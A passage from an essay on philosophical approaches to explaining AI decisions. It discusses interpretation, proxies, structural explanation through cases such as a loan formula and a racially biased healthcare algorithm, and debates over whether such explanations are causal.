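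The philosopher Charles Taylor turned these ideas into a case for interpretive social science in his 1971 essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*. He argued against political scientists who wanted to build their discipline on "brute data", facts that anyone can record without interpreting them. Raising a hand is a vote only among people who have rules for voting. Taylor held that such meanings belong to a shared practice, unlike opinions, which belong to individuals. People must share the practice even to disagree. In a village that decides everything by consensus, for example, nobody can break off negotiations, because the villagers have no notion of separate parties bargaining for their own interests. A survey of opinions could easily miss this because all the respondents take the practice for granted.

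A missed payment requires a contract, a due date and a lender who keeps records, so it is not a brute fact either. If a woman lends her brother money "until things pick up", he may take three years to return it without missing a payment, because the loan has no due date.

### Thick description

The best-known example in interpretive social science is a wink, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle to distinguish thin from thick description. A thin description of a wink covers only the contraction of an eyelid, which also occurs in a twitch. A thick description includes what the movement meant to the people involved, who may have been flirting, mocking someone or sharing a secret.

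Geertz called this work explication and contrasted it with explanation, by which he meant finding the rules of a culture. Some anthropologists of his day hoped to write down rules so complete that anyone who followed them could pass for a native. Geertz thought this was the wrong goal, because the people in a situation often interpret it in several conflicting ways.

"The score was 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9" is a thin description of the refusal. A thick description would have to cover at least the following:

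- What the system's categories stand for. A missed payment stands for being unable or unwilling to repay, and a recent address change perhaps for an unsettled life.
- Who chose them. The bank's managers approved the form, a developer worked with whatever data the bank already had, and a credit bureau decided how late a payment must be to count as missed.
- What they leave out. The file does not record why the applicant moved or how far, or whether the missed payment was for 20 or 2,000.
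- What the decision means in the life and practice it enters. For the bank it is one refusal among thousands. The applicant may take it as a judgement on their character, and if the next lender asks about earlier refusals, it will count against them again.

Much of this information is missing from both the formula and the applicant's file. To get it, someone has to read the bank's documents and talk to people.

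### Deciding what counts

Hildebrandt (2023), in *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning*, argues that researchers who want to make these systems understandable should focus less on the systems' inner workings and more on their research design. She begins with the example of counting the cups in a building. One must first decide what qualifies as a cup, including whether to count a small glass used for espresso or a cup used only for soup. The answers depend on why someone wants the number. Every count relies on such decisions, even if the people counting are unaware of them.

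Machine learning requires the same kind of decision about things that are much harder to define than cups, such as fraudulent behaviour or the inability to repay a loan. Developers need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something they cannot measure directly. According to Hildebrandt, they usually choose one for practical reasons. The data must be available and preferably cheap, and the numbers must be easy to calculate with. In an earlier talk, *The New 'Methodenstreit' in ML* (2022), she lists examples from every stage of a project. Developers use income as a proxy for wealth or well-being, and labelled X-rays as a proxy for correct diagnoses.

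Even "repaid" involves a choice. Suppose that of 100 old borrowers, 80 paid on time, 12 paid in full but more than three months late, and 8 never paid. The bank can report a default rate of 8% or 20%, depending on how it counts the late payers. Suppose also that 10 of the 12 late payers had recently moved, and that their bills had gone to the old address. If the bank counts late payers as defaulters, moving will become a serious warning sign in the trained formula. If it counts them as having repaid, the warning may largely disappear. Someone could examine every weight in the finished formula without learning about this choice.

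The people who label training data face similar choices. Radiologists may disagree about an X-ray, and developers have techniques for smoothing out the disagreement, but Hildebrandt warns that the disagreement may be what one needs to understand. She also objects when people come to treat a measurable proxy as real and the concept it stands for, such as risk, as a vague abstraction from it. Bank staff who think this way no longer treat a score of 0.1 as an estimate of an applicant's risk, because by "risk" they now mean the score.

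Hildebrandt wants people who stand to gain or lose from a proxy to receive an explication of it, so that they can dispute the meaning others have given their actions. She also wants them to help decide that meaning. Her case is mostly conceptual, and she does not show that explications have led any institution to change a proxy. Her practical suggestion is to treat a system's errors, whether false alarms or missed cases, as signs that a case calls for judgement. For example, an outlier in a fraud-detection system would be a reason to investigate further, but not in itself a ground for suspicion.

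A bank would find this difficult, because its wrongful refusals never appear in its figures. To find them, it would have to lend to some applicants its formula rejects.

### The Thick Machine

Hildebrandt's suggestion draws on an experiment in *The Thick Machine*, where Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022) explored whether a neural network could help an anthropologist who, like Geertz, wants to explicate a culture rather than find its rules.

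They used the Facebook reaction as their version of the wink. Since 2016, users have been able to respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as a "like". A "haha" can express amusement, sarcasm or desperation. Munk and colleagues had collected posts and comments from about 71,000 public Danish pages. They found 700,000 pairs of posts and comments in which the commenter had also reacted to the post and both texts were at least 50 characters long. Because "love" was far more common than the other reactions, they randomly deleted pairs until each of the five reactions had 35,000, or 175,000 in all.

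The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers to predict the reaction from the comment, using 80% of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. It was right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then built an arcade machine with emoji buttons and left it on their laboratory's conference table for five days. Their colleagues, who were trained ethnographers and experienced Facebook users, made 188 predictions and were right 52% of the time. That is too few predictions to tell whether the network or the ethnographers were better.

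The network and the players also made some of the same mistakes. Both predicted "angry" for 22% of the comments whose writers had chosen "sad", and neither often confused "love" with "angry". The players recognised 82% of the "love" reactions but only 25% of the "wow" reactions, while the network's results were more even. The players also guessed "love" too often, perhaps because they knew how common it is on Facebook, whereas the network had seen only the balanced data.

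Munk and colleagues were most interested in the network's failures, because there was usually little to interpret when it was right. For example, someone commenting on an appeal to donate chickens to poor families asked how many of the chickens would end up as "fat salaries for management", and the network correctly predicted "angry". One failure involved a comment about the Danish prince who refused to be buried beside the queen because he had never received the title he wanted. The commenter offered to swap problems with him and told him to get a real one. The network predicted "angry", but the commenter had chosen "haha", which could have expressed amusement, contempt, or anger that the commenter was laughing off. Munk and colleagues propose using the network's failures to find such comments and leaving the interpretation to an ethnographer, which makes it less important that nobody can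 explain how the network works.

Their evidence that failures indicate ambiguity is five successes and five failures selected at random. All five failures were "haha" reactions, so the examples might only show that laughter is hard to predict. Some failures may also reflect the network's input, which was a set of weighted words without their order, so it would have missed some meanings that were obvious to any reader. Munk and colleagues acknowledge that a different classifier might have predicted some of these reactions correctly, since others have had good results in detecting satire. The comments would then be just as ambiguous, but the classifier's errors would no longer identify them. A stronger test would have readers rate the ambiguity of many comments without telling them which ones the network got wrong.

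### Watson and the doctors

The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers often found his patients' minds opaque. In *General Psychopathology* (1913), he distinguished two ways of connecting facts about a patient. One can explain them causally, by finding regularities over many cases, or understand them, by putting oneself in the patient's situation and seeing how one mental event arises from another. Jaspers knew that understanding can be convincing and wrong. He pointed out that more people kill themselves in spring than in autumn, even though it seems obvious that gloomy autumn weather could drive people to suicide.

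Philosophers of medicine have applied this distinction to AI, and IBM's Watson for Oncology shows how the distinction can be useful. IBM trained the program to recommend cancer treatments, with extensive help from oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Jie and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared its recommendations with those of teams of specialists. Agreement varied greatly by region and type of cancer, and was as low as 29.9% for stomach cancer when the teams worked in Asian countries.

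One can understand this without knowing how many layers the program had. Surgeons in China and the United States operate on stomach cancer differently and follow different guidelines for the treatment that accompanies surgery. Korean doctors found that Watson recommended drugs they considered outdated. The program's recommendations resemble those of a doctor who trained in New York and then moved to Seoul without learning how doctors there practise. In Hildebrandt's terms, the New York doctors' choices were a proxy for the best treatment. Part of the disagreement may therefore have been between two groups of doctors, so an agreement rate of 29.9% does not necessarily mean that Watson was wrong in the other 70.1% of cases.

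Jaspers's warning applies here too. Researchers studying lung cancer have linked Watson's disagreements with local doctors to mutations that are more common in some populations than in others, and the same might be true of stomach cancer. The story about the doctor from New York would then still be plausible, but it would not be the correct explanation of the disagreement. One could test this by comparing patients with the same mutations in both countries. If the disagreement persisted among them, the mutations could not fully explain it.

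### When people cannot make sense of a decision

An interpretive account is useful to researchers, but the people affected by a decision may need it more. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) use the term "hermeneutic harm" for the emotional and psychological pain people suffer when they are unable, for a long time, to make sense of something that has happened to them. It is a secondary harm, like trauma after a mugging. It can also follow an event that did no objective harm, and a system can cause it while working exactly as intended.

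Their account relies on psychological research about how people cope with unwelcome events. People have general expectations about how things will go and how others ought to treat them. When an event conflicts with these expectations, they can revise their view of the event or the expectations. They suffer hermeneutic harm if they remain unable to do either for a long time.

Rebera and colleagues imagine an AI system rejecting a loan application from a business owner with very good finances. The bank emails her a "Decision Report", an enormous data file that she does not know how to open. At a meeting, the bank's IT staff go through many of the model's features, weights and thresholds but cannot tell her how particular parts of her application affected the result. In another version, a bank manager invites her in, explains the refusal by referring to details of her application, answers her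 objections and suggests other kinds of credit. She still has no loan and may still think the criteria unfair, but she can make sense of the refusal.

Rebera and colleagues conclude that an explanation also has to show respect, and that the manager does this as much through her manner as through her words. They doubt that an AI system could fully replace her. But the two versions also differ in content, since the manager can answer the questions that the IT staff could not. A case with a rude manager who could answer them, or a kind one who could not, would help separate the effect of manner from the effect of the answers.

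Their argument that transparency is not enough uses a different example. A self-driving car calculates that stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing would cause a pile-up behind it, so it hits the pedestrian. The victim may later learn exactly why the car did this, but they expected never to be the subject of such a calculation, and more detail about it will not help. The invented loan formula provides a milder example. It is as transparent as a model can be, yet an applicant could understand every term and still be unable to accept that moving closer to their job should count against them.

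These cases are all imaginary, and Rebera and colleagues do not estimate how often AI systems cause such harm. The research they cite on being denied information is about people whose relatives' murders remained unsolved, a far worse experience than being refused a loan. They accept that many hermeneutic harms are minor.

Rebera and colleagues also say that the truth of an account matters less for making sense of an event than whether the account is coherent and fits a person's other beliefs. Attributing the event to bad luck may be enough. A bank could therefore relieve its customers' distress with a soothing story that the system had considered their circumstances. They warn that explanations designed to be psychologically satisfying make deception easier. An interpretation should therefore not be judged by whether it makes people feel better, although that is a good reason to give them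 one.

### What "recent address changes" stands for

Imagine that an interpreter now investigates the address field. Former managers tell her that loan officers used to interview every applicant and write "settled" or "unsettled" in the file. The officers asked how long the applicant had lived at the present address and, if it was not long, why. When the bank introduced its model, the developer needed a number. The reasons were in handwritten notes, but the bank had every customer's past addresses in its database, so the developer counted the moves.

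On this evidence, the number of moves is a proxy for instability, which was itself a sign of the risk of default. The officers could ask one more question to find out whether a move reflected instability, but the formula cannot. For this applicant the proxy points the wrong way, because someone who moves to be nearer to work has probably made it easier to keep the job, and so to repay the loan.

This interpretation lets the applicant object that their move is not an instance of what the bank meant to count, even though the record of the move is accurate and the bank did the arithmetic correctly. The formula alone would not suggest this objection.

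The interpretation also has consequences that the bank can check. When it tested the formula on 1,000 old loans, the address term excluded 60 people, of whom 18 had defaulted. If the reason for moving made no difference, about 30% of them should have defaulted whatever their reason was. Suppose the bank goes back to its notes and finds the following:

| Reason for moving | People | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
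| Lost a job or a home | 20 | 14 |
| Took a job or moved nearer to one | 25 | 2 |
| Other | 15 | 2 |

These figures would support the interpreter. At 500 earned on each repaid loan and 5,000 lost on each default, the bank would even have made 1,500 by lending to the 25 people who moved for work. One more default, however, would have turned that into a loss of 4,000. Another difficulty is that once applicants know the reason matters, all of them will say they moved for work. The bank will then want to see an employment contract, which will be a new proxy that someone has to interpret.

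### Is there anything to interpret?

A critic might reply that a formula means nothing by its terms, so there is nothing in it to interpret. One response is that some AI systems do work with meanings. Kommers and colleagues argue that generative models, which produce text or images, "do" interpretation, though not as humans do. They point to self-attention, which repeatedly updates a language model's representation of each word using the words around it, and call it "the hermeneutic circle in action". The resemblance is real but limited, because Gadamer's readers come away from a text with different expectations, whereas processing a text normally leaves a language model's weights unchanged.

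*Hermeneutics as impediment to AI in medicine* (2025) uses Gadamer for the opposite purpose. It argues that AI could replace people in practices such as medicine only if human language conveyed meaning without relying on anything beyond the text. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports Maciag's more modest proposal that AI-generated texts deserve interpretation because they are often as fluent as human prose. But fluency only makes readers likely to find a meaning in a text, which they could do even if nobody meant anything by it.

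Interpreting the loan decision does not require settling this dispute. *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (Demichelis, 2024) even uses the hermeneutic tradition to demystify the idea of human-like AI. The people who chose the formula's categories had intentions, although the formula itself has none. Drivers likewise interpret the arrow on a road sign correctly even though the sign has no intentions.

The objection is stronger for the parts of a model that nobody chose. In the small network, the hidden neuron *h* makes every bad mark after the first count for more, but no one at the bank intended anything by it. If the bank used a network that processed every transaction in a customer's account instead of three fields, there would be many more such parts and fewer categories to interpret. Hildebrandt answers that people still choose the training data, the mathematical techniques and the goal. This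 is true, and someone would still have to decide what "repaid" means. But an interpretation of that choice would tell the applicant little about why the network treated their account as it did.

### Hunches and evidence

The sociologist Theodore Abel made the classic objection to understanding as a method in *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1948). Abel describes seeing a neighbour get up from his desk on a cold day, chop wood and light a fire. We connect the cold with the fire by imagining ourselves in his place and applying a maxim from our own experience, that people who feel cold look for warmth. This makes the connection plausible but does not show that he felt cold. He might have lit the fire because he was expecting guests. Abel concluded that understanding relieves our puzzlement and is a good source of hunches, but adds nothing to our knowledge, because it only applies what we already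 believe. To find out how probable a connection is, we need observation and statistics.

Carl Hempel had made a similar argument about historians in 1942. He held that imagining oneself in a historical figure's position can suggest an explanation, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. A historian may be able to explain a paranoid ruler's acts without being able to share his state of mind. A historian may also empathize completely with someone and still be mistaken, as in Jaspers's example of suicides in autumn.

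The objection succeeds against empathy. A manager who imagines moving house, feels unsettled and concludes that movers are bad risks has learned nothing about movers. Max Weber, despite his interest in understanding, also wanted evidence that an interpretation was causally correct. But the interpreter at the bank relied on interviews, old files and the way the developer built the count rather than on empathy. Mantzavinos argues that we can test interpretations like other hypotheses, by comparing what they imply with the evidence. For example, if the bank asks about moves because it wants to trace debtors, it should be willing to ignore a move when the applicant's employer confirms the new address. If it is looking for instability, the confirmation should make no difference.

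Charles Taylor's argument also raises a difficulty for Abel. One of Abel's examples is a link between poor harvests and fewer marriages in a farming community. He wanted statistics to confirm the link, but nobody can count marriages without first understanding what the community treats as a marriage. So interpretation is needed to describe what the statistics measure, as well as to supply hunches. Abel was still right that interpretation can't confirm the link.

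### Rival readings

Interpreters disagree, and their critics doubt that anything could settle their disagreements. Charles Taylor conceded much of this. He wrote that our grounds for a reading "can only be other readings", so someone who rejects all of those readings has no neutral facts to turn to. Kommers and colleagues consider it a strength of the humanities that several valid interpretations can coexist. That may be true of a novel, but the bank has to decide whether to lend.

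Some disputes disappear once it is clear what each side is interpreting. Mantzavinos quotes the literary critic E. D. Hirsch, who distinguished the meaning of a text from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to a particular person or situation. The manager who says the address field is about instability and the applicant who says it punishes ambition may both be right, because the manager is describing what the bank meant by the field and the applicant is describing its significance for their own life.

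Evidence can settle other disputes. In 1757 the philosopher Georg Friedrich Meier proposed that an interpreter should presume that whoever produced a sign did so faultlessly, until there is proof of the opposite. Here, the interpreter would presume that the bank has a sensible purpose for every field on its form, but could give up that presumption. If the developer admits in an email to having included the address count because it was in the database and somewhat improved the predictions, the theory about settled and unsettled lives loses much of its support as an account of this model, however well it describes the old loan officers.

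A disagreement about values may remain after all this. Suppose that people who often change jobs and cities do default slightly more. Further research into the bank's files will not settle whether a lender should call such a life unstable or simply mobile.

### Millions of decisions

Geertz spent months in the field to interpret a single practice, the Balinese cockfight. A large lender may decide a million applications a year, so it cannot study each applicant that closely.

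The bank mostly does not need to interpret each decision individually. It applies the same categories to everyone, so one careful interpretation of the address field bears on every decision that uses it. Individual attention matters most when the category changes the outcome. In the test on old loans, the address term did so for 60 people out of 1,000. At that rate, there would be 60,000 such cases in a million applications. If an employee spent 20 minutes on each, asking why the applicant had moved and checking the answer, the work would take 20,000 hours a year, or about twelve full-time staff. The true figure could be higher, because the bank tested its formula on people who had already received loans, and new applicants may move more often.

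A twenty-minute phone call does not amount to thick description, and the employee would still need someone else's account of what the field is for to know which answers matter. That account would also go out of date. If many employers began letting staff work from anywhere, people would move for reasons the old loan officers never heard, and the bank would have to find out again what a change of address means.

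## Explanation by social structure

People often move for reasons that have little to do with their character or plans. A tenant has to leave when the landlord sells the flat, while a homeowner on the same income can stay for decades. Suppose 40% of the tenants who apply to the bank have moved once recently, compared with 10% of the homeowners, and the two groups have the same incomes and payment records. The formula has no field for renting, but it deducts an average of 0.36 from tenants and 0.09 from homeowners. A structural explanation of the difference would cite constraints on tenants, such as short leases and house prices, rather than facts about individual tenants.

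### Why only one student could get an A

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel gave the standard example in *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A teacher with 50 students decides before the exam to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A, and someone explains that she wrote an original and thoughtful exam. Garfinkel finds this inadequate because several students may have written such exams, and Mary got the only A because hers was the best.

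Haslanger (2015) uses the case in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* to show how much an explanation depends on the contrast someone has in mind. If the question is why Mary got the A and Bob did not, we compare their exams. If the question is why only one student got an A, the exams are irrelevant, because 49 students would have missed out even if all 50 had written excellent exams. With three grades and no curve, there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, ways to grade the class. The curve allows only 50!/(1! × 24! × 25!), or about 3 × 10¹⁵. The teacher has therefore ruled out all but about one in 230 million of the possible results before the exam begins.

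Haslanger's social example is a couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented and have no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby and cannot afford childcare, and women where they live earn 75% of what men earn. Lisa gives up her job because she wants what is best for the family, but presumably Larry wants that too, so her motive doesn't explain why she is the one to quit. The wage gap and the lack of affordable childcare explain it. They would also explain the same choice by a woman with a very different personality, which is why Haslanger considers structural explanations more stable than psychological ones. The pattern can reinforce itself, because employers who expect women to leave will offer them worse jobs.

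Haslanger thinks of a structure as a whole that constrains its parts. Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, objects that people are parts of many wholes that explain nothing about them. Her example is Jason, a poor factory worker who loses his job when the city cancels the only bus that gets him to work by six in the morning. Jason is also part of a family and a church, but neither explains why he lost his job. Ross argues that the bus service does explain the loss, because it acts as a causal constraint. It limits what Jason can do, is external to him, changes more slowly than his decisions, and shapes the outcome without triggering it. If the bus had kept running, he would have kept his job, so the explanation passes Woodward's test.

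### From people to models

In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) apply these ideas to machine learning. They propose that in some socially important applications, the social structure in which people build and use a model partly explains its outputs. They use the philosopher Iris Marion Young's definition of social structure, which includes institutional rules, everyday routines, the distribution of resources, and physical things such as buildings and roads.

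They begin with an invented hiring model that favors men for senior jobs. An attribution method attributes 0.4 of a man's score to his ten years of leadership experience and 0.2 of a woman's score to her seven years. Auditors then discover that 85% of the executives in the training data were men, and that the model deducts 0.1 for each year of a long career gap. Among the candidates, 40% of women have such gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of men, whose gaps average one year. The average deduction across all candidates, including those without gaps, is 0.10 for women and 0.01 for men. The same rule affects the sexes differently because women do more of the childcare.

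The auditors' last finding is less convincing. The model does not account for where candidates live, and Smart and Kasirzadeh connect this with women's greater need to work close to home. This may be a fair criticism of the model, but it does not clearly explain why the man got a higher score.

### The healthcare algorithm

Their main case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a real commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type covered about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, it prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them.

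The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the total cost of their care in the next. It did not use race. The developers used cost as a proxy for medical need, which was defensible because insurers already have the figures, sicker patients generally cost more, and one aim of the programmes was to save money. Other developers, including non-profit hospitals and government agencies, also used cost as a proxy for need.

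The algorithm predicted cost, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost nearly the same amount ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. This gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Smart and Kasirzadeh sometimes leave out that this comparison is between equally sick patients. The qualification matters because Black patients in the sample were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

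To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the patients whom the system put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on illnesses that no algorithm could know about in advance, so a retrained model would not necessarily get that far. The researchers therefore also trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted:

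| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost instead reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

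### What the features leave out

If two patients have the same illnesses, but one had $9,000 worth of care last year and the other $7,200, the second gets a lower score. A feature-based explanation would be that the second patient's past costs were $1,800 lower, and this could be entirely correct. Raising the past costs would raise the score, while changing the patient's race would make no difference because race is not an input. The explanation implies that the patient should have had more expensive treatment last year.

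A ranking of the inputs cannot reveal that the score forecasts spending, because the quantity a model learns to predict is not one of its inputs. It also does not explain why equally ill patients cost different amounts, which social structure can help explain. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other obstacles to care, such as poor transport and the demands of work and childcare. They also cite evidence of distrust, including a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Their own figures are consistent with this account. Black patients were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94, and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

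Still, the study did not test these reasons. It shows clearly that predicting cost put Black patients at a disadvantage, but the structural explanation of the cost difference depends on other research.

The 97th percentile also works like Garfinkel's curve, because only 3 patients in 100 can be above it, however many are seriously ill. Other patients' higher scores may explain why a particular patient did not get help, but explaining why so few people get help requires referring to the size of the programme.

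### Does it explain the model or only the data?

One might accept all this and say that inequality explains the hospital's spending records, while the model merely learned from them. *Theory In, Theory Out* (2020) similarly distinguishes interpreting what a model has learned from asking what in the social world led it to learn that.

The distinction is sound, but an applicant or patient wants to know about a decision, which the data helped to produce. The objection does show that social structure is only part of the explanation. The three retrained models came from the same hospital and the same unequal society, yet the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high in one as in another. Only the choice of what to predict can explain that difference. Ross describes structure and individual choice as interacting causes, like the battery and the switch of a torch. They interact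 here too, since predicting cost would do much less harm if equally ill people received equal care.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much of a system's bias comes from its data and how much from the model. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) examines COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Its regression attributes 79.42% of the bias in the output to the dataset and 20.58% to the model, which made the existing bias worse. The exact figures depend on the regression, but they show that social inequality would be an incomplete explanation even where it is mostly right. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) also finds that bias can enter through an algorithm's design as well as its data.

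### Does it fit everything?

"Structural racism" could explain biased health, credit and bail scores in the same words. If the health algorithm had overestimated Black patients' needs, someone could probably have blamed structural racism for that too. The review article *Social structural explanation* reports a similar complaint from the philosopher Alex Madva, who warns against "Grand Unified Theories of Social Structure and Change". Madva fears that people who group many events under one explanation will ignore the cases that don't fit and overlook the different mechanisms involved.

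The best reply is to give a specific explanation. According to the same review, Rachel Sterken often prefers local structures to broad ones, so the parental leave at Lisa's workplace may explain more than patriarchy does. The local explanation of the health scores is that Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm predicted the cost of care. This explanation would have been false if spending had been equal at equal levels of illness. It also implies that predicting health instead of cost would reduce the disparity, which it did.

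The explanation of the tenants' lower scores can be tested in similar ways. If short leases are responsible, the difference between tenants and homeowners should be smaller in cities where leases are long. Even if it is, the bank's data alone might not be enough to confirm the explanation. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in an article in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, point out that many different causal models can fit the same dataset. Choosing between them takes experiments or knowledge from outside the data.

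### What can one person do with it?

Structural explanations can cite causes that the person affected cannot change, such as the loss of a bus route in Jason's case or the rental market in the refused applicant's. Someone who wants a loan next year will get more use from knowing that an income of 56,000 would have been enough. Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that structural explanations are not always useful and that producing them takes sociological expertise many developers lack.

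But the advice that comes from features can be useless in its own way. "Don't move again" is no help to a tenant whose landlord is selling. A structural explanation at least tells the tenant that the low score does not reflect a personal failing, and it gives them something in common with other tenants, who might complain together. It is most useful to people who can change the system. For the hiring model, Smart and Kasirzadeh suggest requiring a person to review any candidate who loses more than 0.2 mainly because of career gaps. A woman with a gap of 2.5 years loses 0.25 and would get a review. The manufacturer of the health algorithm could likewise change what it predicted without first making American healthcare equal. (Whether a justification of the whole system is enough for the person it turned down is a separate question.)

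### Position, function and meaning

A functional explanation of the health algorithm might be that health systems kept it because it found expensive patients, which helped them control costs. For this to be true, the algorithm must have helped control costs, and that effect must have kept it in use. The structural explanation requires neither, since Black patients' position in the healthcare system can lower their scores even if this benefits nobody and plays no part in keeping the algorithm. The two explanations can overlap when a structure sustains itself, as in Lisa and Larry's case, but a structure can also persist without serving a purpose.

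The difference from interpretation is less sharp. An interpreter would ask how people came to treat spending as a sign of need, while the structural explanation concerns why some patients' spending was low. A cancelled bus, for example, keeps people away from a clinic whatever anyone thinks a visit means. But Haslanger includes shared meanings in social structures. In her example, people can treat an ear of corn as food, merchandise or a religious symbol, and how they treat it affects what they grow. Lenders' idea of a settled life could work in the same way. If they refuse credit to people who move often, those people will find it harder to buy a home and, as tenants, will probably have to move again.

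## Are these explanations really non-causal?

Lenders' idea of a settled life is a matter of meaning, but it also affects the people they refuse. The other explanations involve causes too. The functional explanation of the refusal depends on managers who compare defaults with a target, and Ross treats a bus service as a causal constraint. A critic could conclude that functional and interpretive explanations are just causal explanations in different words.

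### Information about causes

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis defended a very broad version of this view, on which "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". The history of a car crash includes the icy road and the drunk driver, but also the birth of the driver's grandmother. Information about such a history need not name any cause in it. For example, someone who says that a CIA man was present at a sudden death by coincidence is saying that the history does not include a plot.

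On this view, many functional explanations are causal. According to Lewis, "we have lungs because they keep us alive" means that lungs came from some process, whether evolution or creation, that tends to produce life-sustaining organs. Similarly, "the bank deducts points for moves because this reduces its losses" means that some process, perhaps the managers' yearly review or competition between lenders, keeps rules that reduce losses. This seems right for explanations that cite selected functions, since they summarise a causal history. Elster's feedback condition requires the details that the summary leaves out.

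Lewis defines causal information so broadly that some explanations count as causal too easily. Suppose a star stops collapsing, though nothing pushes back, because the laws of physics allow no state more collapsed than the one it has reached. Lewis replies that this explanation still gives causal information, since we learn that the stopping had no causes except those of the collapse itself. Reutlinger, in *Does the Counterfactual Theory of Explanation Apply to Non-Causal Explanations in Metaphysics?*, points out that under other causal theories, this explanation would not count as causal.

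Lewis also admits that some explanations do not describe a causal history. In his example, Walt is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies, but the antibodies do not cause his immunity, since having them is what his immunity consists in. Lewis answers that his thesis covers only particular events, and that Walt's being protected by something or other is not an event. The refusal of the loan is an event, but the fact that the bank's system penalises moves is more like Walt's immunity. Even Lewis could therefore accept a non-causal answer to a question about the system as a whole.

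### Parts, rules and categories

In *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, Ylikoski separates three questions about a broken glass: how it became fragile, what makes it fragile, and why it broke. The first and third are about causes. The second is about the arrangement of the glass's molecules, which did not exist first and then bring about the fragility. Ylikoski calls the relation between the arrangement and the fragility constitution. It takes no time, and it holds between things that do not exist independently of each other.

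The same questions apply to the bank:

- How did the system come to penalise moves? A developer trained it on old loans in which movers repaid less often.
- What makes it a system that penalises moves? It has a weight of −0.9 on address changes, and the bank compares the resulting score with a threshold.
- Why did it refuse this applicant? The file recorded a missed payment and a move, and the income was too low to make up for them.

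The second answer is constitutive, and role functions belong with it, since they concern what a part does now, however it got there.

Interpretation often depends on what makes something a member of a category. People also call this relation constitutive, but Ylikoski warns against confusing it with what gives something a certain property. In an election, a voter puts a cross on the ballot paper, and the rules make that cross a vote. Similarly, suppose the applicant paid a bill 35 days late, and the credit bureau counts any payment more than 30 days late as missed. The late payment did not cause the missed payment, because they are the same event. If the limit had been 60 days, the same behaviour would not have counted as missing a payment. The bureau's entry of a 1 in the file is a separate event, and it did cause the score to be lower.

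Peter Winch thought that rules and concepts were essential to understanding social life in general. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, illustrate his view with war, which becomes unintelligible if one looks only at the physical fighting and ignores the ideas involved. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Winch also made claims about whole societies. Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, finds Winch persuasive on how we understand individuals but thinks that none of his claims about social regularities and institutions is well established.

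### Having a reason and acting on it

The strongest case for non-causal explanation may be an employee who refuses a loan for a reason. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), Georg Henrik von Wright proposed that we understand such actions through a "practical syllogism". For the employee, it would run as follows:

1. She intends to keep the bank's losses low.
2. She thinks that she cannot do so unless she refuses this loan.
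3. Therefore, she sets herself to refuse it.

According to Raatikainen's *Explanation and Understanding Revisited*, von Wright accepted Hume's principle that a cause and its effect must be logically independent. He thought that an intention and an action are not, because we can verify the syllogism's conclusion only by verifying its premises, and its premises only by verifying its conclusion. If the employee calmly approved the loan, we would doubt that she had wanted to keep losses low or had thought a refusal necessary. Von Wright also assumed that causes require general laws, and the syllogism contains none.

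Donald Davidson answered earlier versions of this argument in his 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, which opens the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). His main point was that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. Suppose the employee believes that movers are bad risks but also dislikes the applicant's accent. The syllogism above fits her refusal even if she refused only because of the accent. Davidson argued that to say which reason she acted on, we need to explain the word "because", and he knew of no satisfactory alternative to a causal explanation. She might not know herself which reason it was. In Davidson's example, someone poisons Charles wanting both to spare him pain and to get rid of him, and may be wrong about which motive was responsible.

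In response to the argument about logical independence, Davidson said that causation relates events, however we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by virtue of its wording, but something still caused the fire. He made a similar point about laws. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, there need only be a law that covers the two events under some description, not a law about events reported on those pages.

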